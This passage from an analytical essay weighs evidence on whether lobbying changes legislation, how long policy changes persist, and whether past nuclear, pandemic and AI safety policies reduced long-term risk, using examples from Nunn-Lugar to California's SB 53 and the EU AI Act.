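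The estimate also leaves out anything lobbyists did before a proposal reached Congress. Some of the most valuable lobbying may consist of getting a measure into a bill or keeping it out. Kang studied only one industry in one Congress, so the 0.05-point estimate may not hold for others.

### Calls and emails from voters

Two experiments in American states by the political communication researcher Daniel Bergan found far larger effects on individual votes. Bergan chose at random which legislators would hear from supporters of a bill, so the results can't be explained by advocates picking the most promising targets.

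In the first experiment, published in 2009, an anti-smoking coalition had emails about a workplace smoking ban sent to 72 New Hampshire legislators. Another 71 legislators received none. Dickens, who used this experiment in the model of letters to legislators, put the effect at 20 percentage points.

The raw differences were smaller than 20 points, according to Animal Ask. In a vote on whether to set the bill aside, 62% of the legislators who were sent emails supported the bill, compared with 48% of the others. In the vote on passing it, the figures were 50% and 42%. The 20-point figure presumably comes from adjusting for differences between the groups. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 14 points about one time in eleven, and at least 8 points about one time in three.

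*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports the second experiment, which took place in Michigan in 2011 during a campaign for a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator straight away. Legislators the researchers picked for these calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

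Legislators were meant to get 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the number made no clear difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggested that a handful may be enough because state legislators rarely hear from voters on most subjects. But members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so another 22 would hardly stand out.

Bergan also expected smaller effects on issues that get more publicity or divide the parties. The bullying bill had some conservative opponents, but there was little other campaigning on it. An AI bill might have faced similar conditions in 2015, but wouldn't after the 2026 midterms.

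### Briefings from lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists can persuade legislators by giving them useful information. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 and found no significant effect in any of them.

Only one experiment involved meetings. A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed 22 legislators in a Southern state, each on four of 16 bills. The researchers then checked who cosponsored the bills (publicly signed on as supporters). Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were assigned to be briefed on and 16.3% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly −5 to +3. This result makes a 12-point effect very unlikely but doesn't rule out a gain of 2 points.

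A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. Their cosponsorship rate was 26.7%, but this was inflated because the staffer had by chance received more of the popular bills. The adjusted effect was 4 points, with a range of about −2 to +10. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. This experiment alone can't establish that, though it is plausible, and an earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect of about 5 points.

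In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. Two of these tested only the effect of adding a one-page research report, not the lobbying as a whole, because the comparison group got the same request without the report. In the last experiment, the comparison group got nothing, and no legislator in either group posted the message. These experiments are weak tests of what a good lobbyist can do, but they should discourage anyone who plans to change policy by emailing reports.

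Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by others. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't win over state legislators, but found some evidence that calls from voters did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, while the same conversation in the capitol building had no measurable effect.

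### Why the results can all be true

| Study | Who made contact | What the researchers measured | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Energy companies' lobbyists | Whether a proposal became federal law | 0.05 on average |
| Bergan's 2009 experiment | Supporters of a smoking ban | State legislators' votes | 8 and 14 before adjustment |
| Bergan and Cole | Voters | State legislators' votes | About 12 |
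| Camp and colleagues, meetings | A veterans' advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2, not significant |
| Camp and colleagues, emails and letters | College lobbyists | Posts on Twitter | −1.4 to 0, not significant |

Advocacy can change many votes but have very little effect on which laws pass. Suppose calls from voters make each of 100 legislators 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill, which adds 12 votes on average. A bill that would have got 60 votes now gets 72, and one that would have got 30 gets 42, so the calls change neither result. They change the result only if the vote would have been close. Most federal proposals never get a vote, and for these a campaign has to persuade the few people who control the agenda.

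Researchers often study individual legislators because better data are scarce. Butler and Miller (2022) point out in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few legislatures collect and publish information about lobbying on each bill.

Who contacts a legislator also matters. A legislator may care about a voter's opinion because voters decide whether the legislator stays in office. A lobbyist with a research report can offer only an argument, and the legislator knows that someone is paying the lobbyist to make it.

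Experienced lobbyists often say that their influence comes from relationships they have built over years. The experiments can't show whether this is true. The lobbyists who worked with Camp and colleagues already had strong relationships in the legislature, and the researchers varied only whether a legislator got an extra briefing or report. Any sympathy built up over years of acquaintance would have been equal in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

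Clients pay lobbyists for their connections. Kang cites research showing that lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose 24% of their revenue when that senator leaves office. But this doesn't prove that clients get the laws they want in return, since the connections may mainly benefit the lobbyists.

Lobbying may work better when it asks for a small piece of a budget. Matt Lerner's review of the research includes a study of American cities by Goldstein and You. Cities that spent 10% more on lobbying got about 10% more in earmarks, which are sums that Congress sets aside for specific local projects. The average city spent about $20,000 and received about $1 million, so an extra $2,000 brought in about $100,000. A rule that binds every DNA manufacturer is much harder to win than money for one city's new bus station, which few people have a reason to oppose.

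### What the reviewers concluded

In 2020, Lerner reviewed the research on lobbying Congress and gave a confidence level for each of five main conclusions. Lerner withdrew two of them after discussions with readers.

| Conclusion | Lerner's confidence | Withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving policymakers information can shift policy | 85% | No |
| Groups with more resources are no more likely to succeed in general | 80% | Yes |
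| A dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it | 70% | No |
| Lobbying works better on issues that the public isn't paying attention to | 65% | Yes |
| The side that lobbies more is slightly more likely to win | 60% | No |

Lerner was 85% confident that lobbying can make a difference, however small, which is compatible with Kang's 0.05 points. Lerner thought any given campaign for a new policy was extremely unlikely to succeed, but raising the chance slightly might still be worth the money. Lerner also found almost no published papers that reported no effect, which suggests that some researchers had left such results unpublished. Experiments by Camp and colleagues have since filled a little of that gap.

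Animal Ask went further and advised against using any estimates from this literature to model lobbying. The advice is sound for success rates, because the figures near 50% don't measure what a campaign adds, and many charities want laws that have hardly any precedent. But Animal Ask believed that only one study, Bergan's from 2009, had measured the added effect, and its list of studies left out Kang and the Michigan experiment. Those two studies are too narrow to supply a number for every campaign, but they give a funder reason to question a model that assumes an added effect of 5 points for an ordinary bill in Congress.

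Animal Ask preferred to rely on experts or on panels of people with good forecasting records. A campaign's own staff are probably the wrong people to estimate its effect, because lobbyists rate their own success more highly than outcomes justify, according to research that Animal Ask cites.

### Subjects that nobody is fighting over

Advocates for obscure measures, such as a better list of national risks, could reasonably hope to succeed more often than energy companies, because no organised group opposes them and officials may not have made up their minds. Researchers have also mostly studied controversial issues, where public opinion and rival groups leave advocates the least influence.

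Having no opponents is often a bad sign for a proposal. Of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, 17 had only one side, and in 15 of these that side wanted to change the existing policy. The lack of opposition was a good predictor of failure. In Kang's figures, too, proposals with lobbying on both sides passed more often than those with only supporters. Companies don't bother to fight a proposal that has little chance of passing, and they may start to oppose it as soon as its chances improve.

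This doesn't mean that opposition helps a bill. If officials are unaware of a proposal, a small group that gets their attention could make a large difference. In Lerner's example from the field of long-term risk, Terry Dawson, an adviser to the science committee of the House of Representatives, apparently persuaded its chairman around 1991 to make NASA study how to detect and deflect asteroids. Astronomers now track the vast majority of the asteroids the resulting programme was looking for. But the case is a famous success, like Karnofsky's examples, and because Dawson already worked for the committee, it is better evidence for having an ally inside government than for campaigning from outside.

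The research also provides little evidence about work that doesn't involve legislation. The parliamentary group that Hilton worked for mostly asked the British government for promises and better planning, neither of which requires a majority in two chambers. Officials may grant such requests more easily than Congress passes laws, but none of the experiments described here measured this.

A funder can ask why a government hasn't already adopted an obscure measure. If officials have never heard of it, a few good meetings could matter a great deal. If several officials have considered it and lost interest, the lack of opponents is no reason for optimism, and campaigners need to explain what will change those officials' minds.

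## How long policy changes last

A law makes a difference only during the years when it is in force and otherwise wouldn't have been. Suppose a campaign wins a ban on leaded paint in 2030. If a later government repeals the ban in 2037, the campaign gained seven years. If nobody repeals it, but the government would have passed the same ban in 2033 anyway, the campaign gained only three. The number of years gained is the policy's persistence, which is the "years of difference" in the formula for a grant's benefit per dollar.

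Most modellers have guessed how long a policy change lasts. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (username zdgroff) wrote that effective altruist organisations typically assume about five years. One report on ballot initiatives assumed four. Founders Pledge estimated that the Clean Air Task Force had brought American rules on coal plants forward by 18 months. Freitas-Groff suspected that many people who used such figures thought them too low but wanted to be cautious.

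Policy changes may have much longer effects. Oregon has an income tax and neighbouring Washington had none. Freitas-Groff traced the difference to choices the states made nearly a century ago, and he wanted to know whether such lasting effects were typical.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Counting how many old laws are still in force isn't enough to show how much the original votes mattered. A law that won 70% of the vote may survive because people like it, and it would probably have passed a few years later if it had failed the first time. A proposal that won only 30% may still not be law a century later because people never wanted it. Comparing the two would exaggerate the effect of the original vote.

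Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at close votes. He collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to a referendum since 1900, all of which finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share of the vote they needed, usually 50%. A proposal that gets 50.4% is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.6%, and rain in one city might have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. If many more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force decades later, the likely reason is that they passed.

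Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The researcher plots the later outcome against the vote share and looks for a jump at the threshold. Popularity rises smoothly across the threshold, so it can't explain a jump. The method fails if somebody can push results just over the threshold, for example by finding a few extra votes after a count, but this is difficult when many thousands of people vote.

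Results can depend heavily on the choice of method. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used regression discontinuity to study local votes on preserving open land. Their results differed by about a factor of ten from those of an ordinary comparison they also ran between towns that passed a measure and towns that rejected one.

### From five years to fifty

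A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed within a few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, puts the gap at 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years.

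The average number of extra years comes from adding up the gap over time:

> Extra years = the sum, over every year since the vote, of (share of winners in force − share of losers in force)

The day after the vote, the gap between winning and losing proposals is 100 percentage points, because all the winners have passed and none of the losers have. A century later it is about 40 points. The total effect of passing over that century depends on how quickly the gap narrows.

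| How the gap falls from 100 points to 40 | Extra years over the first century |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 40 |
| In a straight line over 20 years, then no further | 46 |
| By the same proportion every year | 65 |

The gap narrowed fastest in the early years, so the true figure is probably below 65 years. Even 40 years would be eight times the usual assumption of five.

Freitas-Groff went further and suggested the average was probably at least 100 years, because the gap was closing so slowly by the end of the century that it should last well into the next one. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it counts decades that nobody has observed. If the gap kept shrinking by the same proportion every year, the total would be about 109 years, with 44 of them coming after the first century. When a commenter pressed him, he said he could see using 50 to 100 years for most issues, but still thought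 5 to 10 was far too low.

How long a policy's effect lasts can determine which grants look worthwhile. The invented helmet campaign saved a life for every $12,500 spent by bringing a law forward eight years. If the campaign's effect lasted 50 years instead, it would save a life for every $2,000.

But a campaign with almost no influence achieves little on average, even if the policy change lasts a long time. If a campaign adds 5 percentage points to a law's chance of passing, and the law would make a difference for 5 years, the campaign adds a quarter of a year of the law on average. One that adds only 0.05 points, as Kang's energy lobbyists did, adds a fortieth of a year even if the law makes a difference for 50 years.

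John Halstead, who had evaluated policy work using cautious assumptions about persistence, thought the study considerably strengthened the case for such work, but pointed out that bad laws last too. If nobody knows whether an AI rule would raise or lower the risk, multiplying its effect by ten also multiplies the possible damage by ten.

### Why nobody goes back to change them

Freitas-Groff argues that the results last because people stop paying attention. A policy usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, and few people care enough to repeal what passed or revive what failed. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), which reprints the abstract of his paper, describes policies that persist even when they become unpopular or economically damaging. The inattention that Baumgartner and colleagues found among officials in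 Washington makes laws hard to pass, but also makes them easy to keep once passed.

An older explanation, from Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence* (1995), is that a policy encourages its beneficiaries to do things that make them value it more. For example, if a county subsidises a ferry, people may buy houses on the island and then fight to keep the subsidy. This surely happens sometimes, but Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the policies in his data created their own support, or that voters changed their minds after seeing a policy in action.

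He also checked whether the result came from trivial laws that nobody would bother to repeal, and it didn't seem to. Policies with a large expected effect on the state's budget persisted about as much as the rest, and so did those he rated more important on a five-point scale. The pattern was similar for left-wing and right-wing policies and across subjects. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap larger, because states often delete such laws.

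Policies were less persistent if they got more news coverage before the election campaign or directly affected more people, though Freitas-Groff said the effect was not dramatic. The finding suggests that a rule on checking DNA orders would outlast a famous AI law if both were equally well designed.

Policies that politicians can adjust by degrees also seem to persist less. A ban on a particular cage either passes or fails, but legislators who reject a 10% tax can come back with a 4% one. Freitas-Groff found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He thought the original vote on a tax or federal bill might eventually make no difference to whether some version passed. A funder who funds a campaign for a strict federal AI law should therefore ask how much better that law would be than the weaker one that might follow a defeat.

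Washington's income tax is a recent example. In March 2026 the governor signed a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, which takes effect in 2028 (KNKX, *Latest results for the 3 initiatives on every Washington voter's ballot*, 2026). In November voters refused to repeal it, by 58% to 42% (Los Angeles Times, *California nixed a billionaire tax*, 2026). The tax still faces a court challenge, which the state's Supreme Court will probably decide in 2027 (Greenstone, *WA millionaires tax supporters claim victory as repeal effort concedes*). Even if it survives, most Washington residents will pay no state income tax. The difference between Washington and Oregon on income tax has lasted nearly a century and is only now starting to shrink.

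### Losers who try again

Gill and colleagues studied what happens after a defeat, using records of 1,640 referendums on paying to preserve open land, held in 1,031 American towns and cities between 1988 and 2012. Within five years, places that had narrowly rejected a measure held on average about 0.47 more referendums than places that had narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the places that narrowly rejected a measure voted again, and more than a quarter eventually passed one.

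This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that much of the catching up happens early. But a later win may not make up for an early loss, since the places that lost at first never received, on average, as much conservation money as those that won. Delay can also do permanent damage, because a town that finds the money five years late can't preserve a meadow that a developer has already built on.

The 40-point gap understates what some campaigns achieve, because it measures the effect of passing an existing proposal whose supporters often try again after a defeat. If a funder pays for a campaign that nobody else would run, and wouldn't pay for a second attempt, a defeat is more likely to be final. Freitas-Groff used a method from research on school funding to remove the effect of later attempts. He estimated that a successful campaign of this kind raises the chance that the policy is in force later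 by about 60 points. The method assumes that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on the fifth, which he called a fairly strong assumption, but it is hard to dispute that a win matters more when nobody would try again.

Passing a policy today makes less difference if it has broad support, because it would probably pass eventually anyway. In a simulation Freitas-Groff later added to the paper, persistence after a century was about a quarter lower for proposals with more than 55% support.

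This complicates Hilton's advice to look for measures that only need a nudge, because winning them may matter for less time. In the earlier example, the same effort raised a likelier measure's chance of passing by 7.5 percentage points and an unlikely one's by 0.9 points. Suppose the likelier measure would otherwise have passed ten years later, while passing the unlikely one makes a difference for 60 years. The effort would then gain an expected 0.75 years of the first measure or 0.54 years of the second. The likelier measure is still the better choice, but its advantage falls from about eightfold to about 1.4 times.

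### A law can outlive its usefulness

Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy, or some version of it, was in force, not whether it still did any good. A rule requiring DNA manufacturers to check their orders could stay in force for a century but stop mattering in fifteen years if laboratories start printing their own DNA.

Vasco Grilo raised this objection in the comments on Freitas-Groff's post. He suspected that modellers chose five years partly to allow for such problems. A modeller who assumes the full initial benefit for five years and then nothing may reach the same total as one who assumes a benefit that fades over fifty. Changing five years to fifty without lowering the yearly benefit would then overstate the total. Grilo suggested measuring outcomes directly, such as the number of hens in cages. Freitas-Groff agreed that the duration and the yearly benefit depend on each other, but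 didn't think this could justify a duration as short as five years.

Substitutes for a failed policy are another problem. If voters reject a law on the treatment of farm animals, the state may later shrink its farming industry in some other way, and the animals may end up no worse off. Freitas-Groff counted obvious substitutes but could have missed looser ones. He guessed that the missed ones made little difference, because persistence was similar across subjects even though some offer many more substitutes than others. This evidence is indirect, and he said he still wondered about the issue.

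Most policy work on long-term risks doesn't aim at a state referendum, but Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of American legislation and foreign referendums, which covered shorter periods. Executive orders are harder to judge. A president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, as happened to the main American order on AI in 2025, but Freitas-Groff mentions research that found such orders were repealed even less often than the referendums he studied. That research can't show how many of the orders a later president would have issued anyway. An agency programme can also fade without being repealed, because it needs staff and a new budget every year. The promises that Hilton's parliamentary group won from the British government are even less like a law that voters approved, so it would be a mistake to assume they will last fifty years.

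### If AI changes everything first

Freitas-Groff named rapid AI progress as a reason why a policy might stop mattering long before anyone repealed it. If AI makes a law irrelevant ten years after it passes, the law can't gain more than ten useful years. If the gap between winners and losers also falls in a straight line from 100 points to 70 during that decade, the average gain is 8.5 years. The old assumption of five years would then be too low by a factor of 1.7, rather than ten.

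Counting years is also a poor way to measure what a law achieves against a danger that comes only once. Suppose the risk from AI is concentrated in 2030 and 2031. A safety rule that starts in 2029 could provide nearly all of its benefit even if Congress repeals it in 2032. If the rule started in 2032, it would provide almost no benefit, even if it lasted a century. Moving the start date from 2032 to 2029 would therefore account for nearly all of the rule's benefit, but it would count as only three years in a model that measures years of difference.

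Engineered pandemics may remain a threat for much longer than the period of greatest danger from AI, so it matters more that pandemic policies last. A funder who expects the pandemic threat to continue for 50 years has good reason to prefer an obscure rule that nobody will think of repealing. If a funder expects the worst danger from AI within a few years, whether a measure can pass and take effect in time should matter much more than how long it lasts.

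## Whether adopted policies have reduced long-term risks

A campaign can win a law that lasts for decades but doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. Whether a law reduces the risk is the hardest step to check, because these catastrophes are so rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an engineered pandemic, and a new law might halve it. The chance of getting through ten years without such a pandemic is about 95% if the law works and 90% if it doesn't. Someone who first gave the law a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 51% after ten years without one.

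Funders therefore have to look for earlier signs, such as weapons destroyed or companies that changed how they test their products. They also have to ask whether those changes would have happened anyway.

### Securing Soviet weapons

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. American experts wanted the United States to help store and destroy some of them before anyone could steal or sell them. That November, Congress authorised $500 million from the defence budget. The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar, after senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

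*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) examined how much of this was due to philanthropy. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. The MacArthur Foundation gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 1989. With Carnegie's support, a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter wrote a study of how Soviet control over the weapons could break down. On 19 November 1991, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with the two senators. Carter helped their staff draft the law the same day and briefed a larger group of senators two days later. Within ten days of the first meeting, the Senate approved the plan 86 to 8.

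A similar plan had just failed, which allows a rough comparison. Six days before the meeting, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had withdrawn a proposal that covered both humanitarian aid and help with the weapons. Several senators who had opposed that plan supported the new one, and Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly.

But other things had changed besides Carter's briefing. The plan now had a Republican sponsor, and the senators presented it as national security instead of foreign aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington that autumn to ask for help. Nunn had been worrying about the weapons for months, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed something like it without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast.

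An account from the Commonwealth Club gives philanthropy more credit, saying that scholars funded mainly by Carnegie conceived the whole approach. A case study that Soskis quotes is more careful, and calls drawing a straight line from the grants to the law "a gross oversimplification".

By December 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons. This is much better evidence of lower risk than exists for most policies, since a dismantled warhead can't be stolen. But these totals don't measure how much the risk fell, because Russia would have retired some of these weapons anyway and it kept thousands of others.

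If a similar law would have passed a year later, the foundations brought the programme forward by one year and shouldn't claim credit for all 7,514 warheads. But that year may have mattered far more than a typical one, because the old system of control was collapsing and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were inheriting three of the world's eight largest arsenals. I think Nunn-Lugar is the strongest case in this section that philanthropy has reduced a long-term risk through policy.

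### A hundred million dollars in a bad decade

MacArthur later funded a much larger nuclear programme but could point to far fewer results. Between October 2014 and June 2020, its Nuclear Challenges programme made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, and to get rid of their stockpiles. It aimed for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and wide commitment to a negotiated agreement on these materials by 2030. American law doesn't allow private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying, so the money went mainly to research, advice to officials, and talks between experts and officials from different countries.

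MacArthur hired outside evaluators to check its progress. ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) found that the grantees had contributed to four national policy developments:

- The United States closed a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina.
- It also funded research into whether its naval submarines could run on uranium that is unsuitable for weapons.
- Workable options emerged for Japan's excess plutonium.
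- Finland pursued long-term storage for its nuclear material.

These are real achievements, but ORS Impact couldn't say how they would lead to a global agreement. Work on a treaty to end production had stalled, and the evaluators doubted that the grantees could restart it. The United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and two other major agreements. The system of treaties and norms was considerably weaker in 2020 than when the programme began. The numbers of nuclear weapons and nuclear-armed countries had hardly changed, and the evaluators found it hard to connect even this stability to the grants.

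The programme may still have done some good. The evaluators thought the grantees had slowed the decline by keeping countries talking. But they had no comparison showing how bad things would have been in 2020 without the grants, so a funder can't tell whether the $100 million improved safety at all.

The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field, and spent about $30 million more before it left. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that this money brought more diverse people into nuclear policy and helped important organisations find new funding. Those results describe the health of the field rather than the level of nuclear risk, which the same summary says was heightened when the programme ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

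In both cases, experts studied a problem, got to know officials and had proposals ready. But in 1991 a powerful senator was already looking for a plan, while after 2017 the White House was leaving agreements that the grantees wanted to protect. A funder would therefore think such work was a bargain or a waste depending on whether they looked only at 1991 or only at 2015 to 2020.

A nuclear programme, like the Center for AI Policy, might be worth keeping through years of little policy progress so that it is ready for the next chance to change policy. But MacArthur would have had to pay for several more years without knowing whether that chance would come.

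### A good proposal that Congress didn't fund

COVID-19 should have made it much easier to win support for pandemic policy. In March 2021 President Biden proposed $30 billion to protect the country against future pandemics. That September the White House published a $65 billion plan for faster vaccines, better tests and protective equipment. Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by Gabe Bankman-Fried and funded largely by his brother Sam, campaigned for the $30 billion.

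Negotiators in Congress repeatedly cut the plan's proposed funding. The spending law that finally passed in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, included no money for it.

This is strong evidence that a disaster, a rich donor and a sympathetic president are not enough. It is weaker evidence that the campaign was a bad bet, because raising the chance of getting $30 billion by even a tenth of a percentage point was worth $30 million in expected spending. But some of the $30 billion would have gone to things that hardly reduced the risk of an extreme pandemic.

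Congress did pass a smaller measure in December 2022, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. The office opened in 2023, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration had left it with almost no staff. The law is still in force, but an office with so few staff can do little to prepare for a pandemic.

### Britain's biological security strategy

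The British government published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. It promised a national network to detect outbreaks, a system for tracking new biological threats, and a minister responsible for the subject. The government put its total spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the donor-funded think tank that Hilton praised in 2022, had pressed for a stronger approach to extreme biological risks. But Britain already had a strategy from 2018, which the government said in March 2021 it would review, and after COVID-19 a new one was very likely. Advocates could more plausibly have influenced the new strategy's contents, for example by getting more attention for engineered diseases.

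A later measure shows how hard it is to turn a strategy into a lower risk. In October 2024 the government published guidance asking companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. Many of the leading suppliers had already been checking orders for years, and because the guidance is voluntary, suppliers that don't want to pay for checks can ignore it. It reduces the risk only if it leads more suppliers to carry out checks, or laboratories to stop buying from those that don't.

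The strategy probably did some good, since a country that detects an outbreak a week earlier has a better chance of containing it. No one has a good estimate of how much good it did, and only a serious outbreak will really test the network.

### An American order that lasted 15 months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main American AI policy of the early 2020s. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Effective altruist money had some influence on the order. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft it. The White House would probably have issued some kind of order anyway, because ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject and officials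 had already negotiated voluntary safety promises with the largest companies.

President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. It had been in force for less than 15 months, and no model in that period was close to causing the kind of catastrophe its supporters feared. Its direct effect on the risk was therefore probably tiny.

Some of the work that the order started outlasted its revocation. The government had created an AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order, and the institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute and narrowed its purpose but kept it open. The order had also led to a rule that laboratories with federal grants should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen purchases. In May 2025 Trump told officials to replace that rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.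 These effects are hard to add up, but a funder who looked only at the revocation would underestimate what the order achieved.

### California's second attempt

California then became the main place for American AI legislation. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. One of the bill's official sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy had funded. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people would use them.

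Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended that the state trust companies to manage their own risks but verify what they say. Senator Scott Wiener added this idea to a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures about 50 people. Developers also must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not punish certain employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't require outside audits or include the liability for disasters that SB 1047 would have created.

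The bill also became weaker in the legislature after the technology industry lobbied against it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), found that late amendments reduced the number of employees the bill protects.

Without the advocates, California probably would not have had such a law by 2025, since the experts' report came out of the fight over SB 1047. That bill failed but led to a weaker one that passed. Anthropic's support may also have helped. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company would have preferred a federal law but said that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one.

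The law's effect on what companies do is harder to see. In its first year, it probably changed what they wrote more than which experiments they ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies before it passed, and sixteen companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. For these companies, SB 53 mainly makes it harder to stop publishing and riskier to publish something false, which could matter a lot if competition later tempts a company to drop its policy.

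Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends SB 53 on different grounds: it is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. Ziosi argues that AI changes so fast that a strict rule may soon be useless, while waiting may leave people unprotected. This is a sensible reason to start with transparency, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls the right starting point. But most of the benefit then depends on a second law that doesn't exist yet. Ziosi adds that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure that it learns enough about serious incidents.

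### New York, Illinois and the attempts to stop them

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine is now $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

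The act is still stronger than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, large developers must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter, and members of the public can report suspected incidents. Illinois has passed a law that also requires independent audits. Neither state's law takes effect until January 2027, so enforcement of these laws can't have reduced any risk yet, though companies may already be preparing. New York has opened its registration website, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

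Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in both states. If that's right, its advocates' work led to laws in more than one state. But New York's legislature had passed its bill before Wiener expanded SB 53, so SB 53 could have inspired only the final version of New York's law, which was weaker than the original.

Advocates also had to stop the federal government from overriding these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans failed to get a similar measure into a defence bill that December, and Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes pride in having opposed all three attempts (California Department of Justice,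 *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

AI safety groups campaigned against the ban too, but so did governors and attorneys general from both parties, and people worried about children's safety and musicians' rights. With so many allies, no single group can have contributed much. Defending state laws was also easier than passing them, which fits the research on lobbying. The defence was still worthwhile, because a ten-year ban could have wiped out every state law on AI at once.

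### Europe's power to inspect models

The European Union has the most far-reaching written rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, lobbied for such rules, and the final act, adopted in 2024, included them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would probably have forced legislators to deal with these models anyway. The institute may have helped most by raising the subject a year earlier, so that draft rules already existed when legislators became interested.

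Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce the worst risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's highest fine for a single violation.

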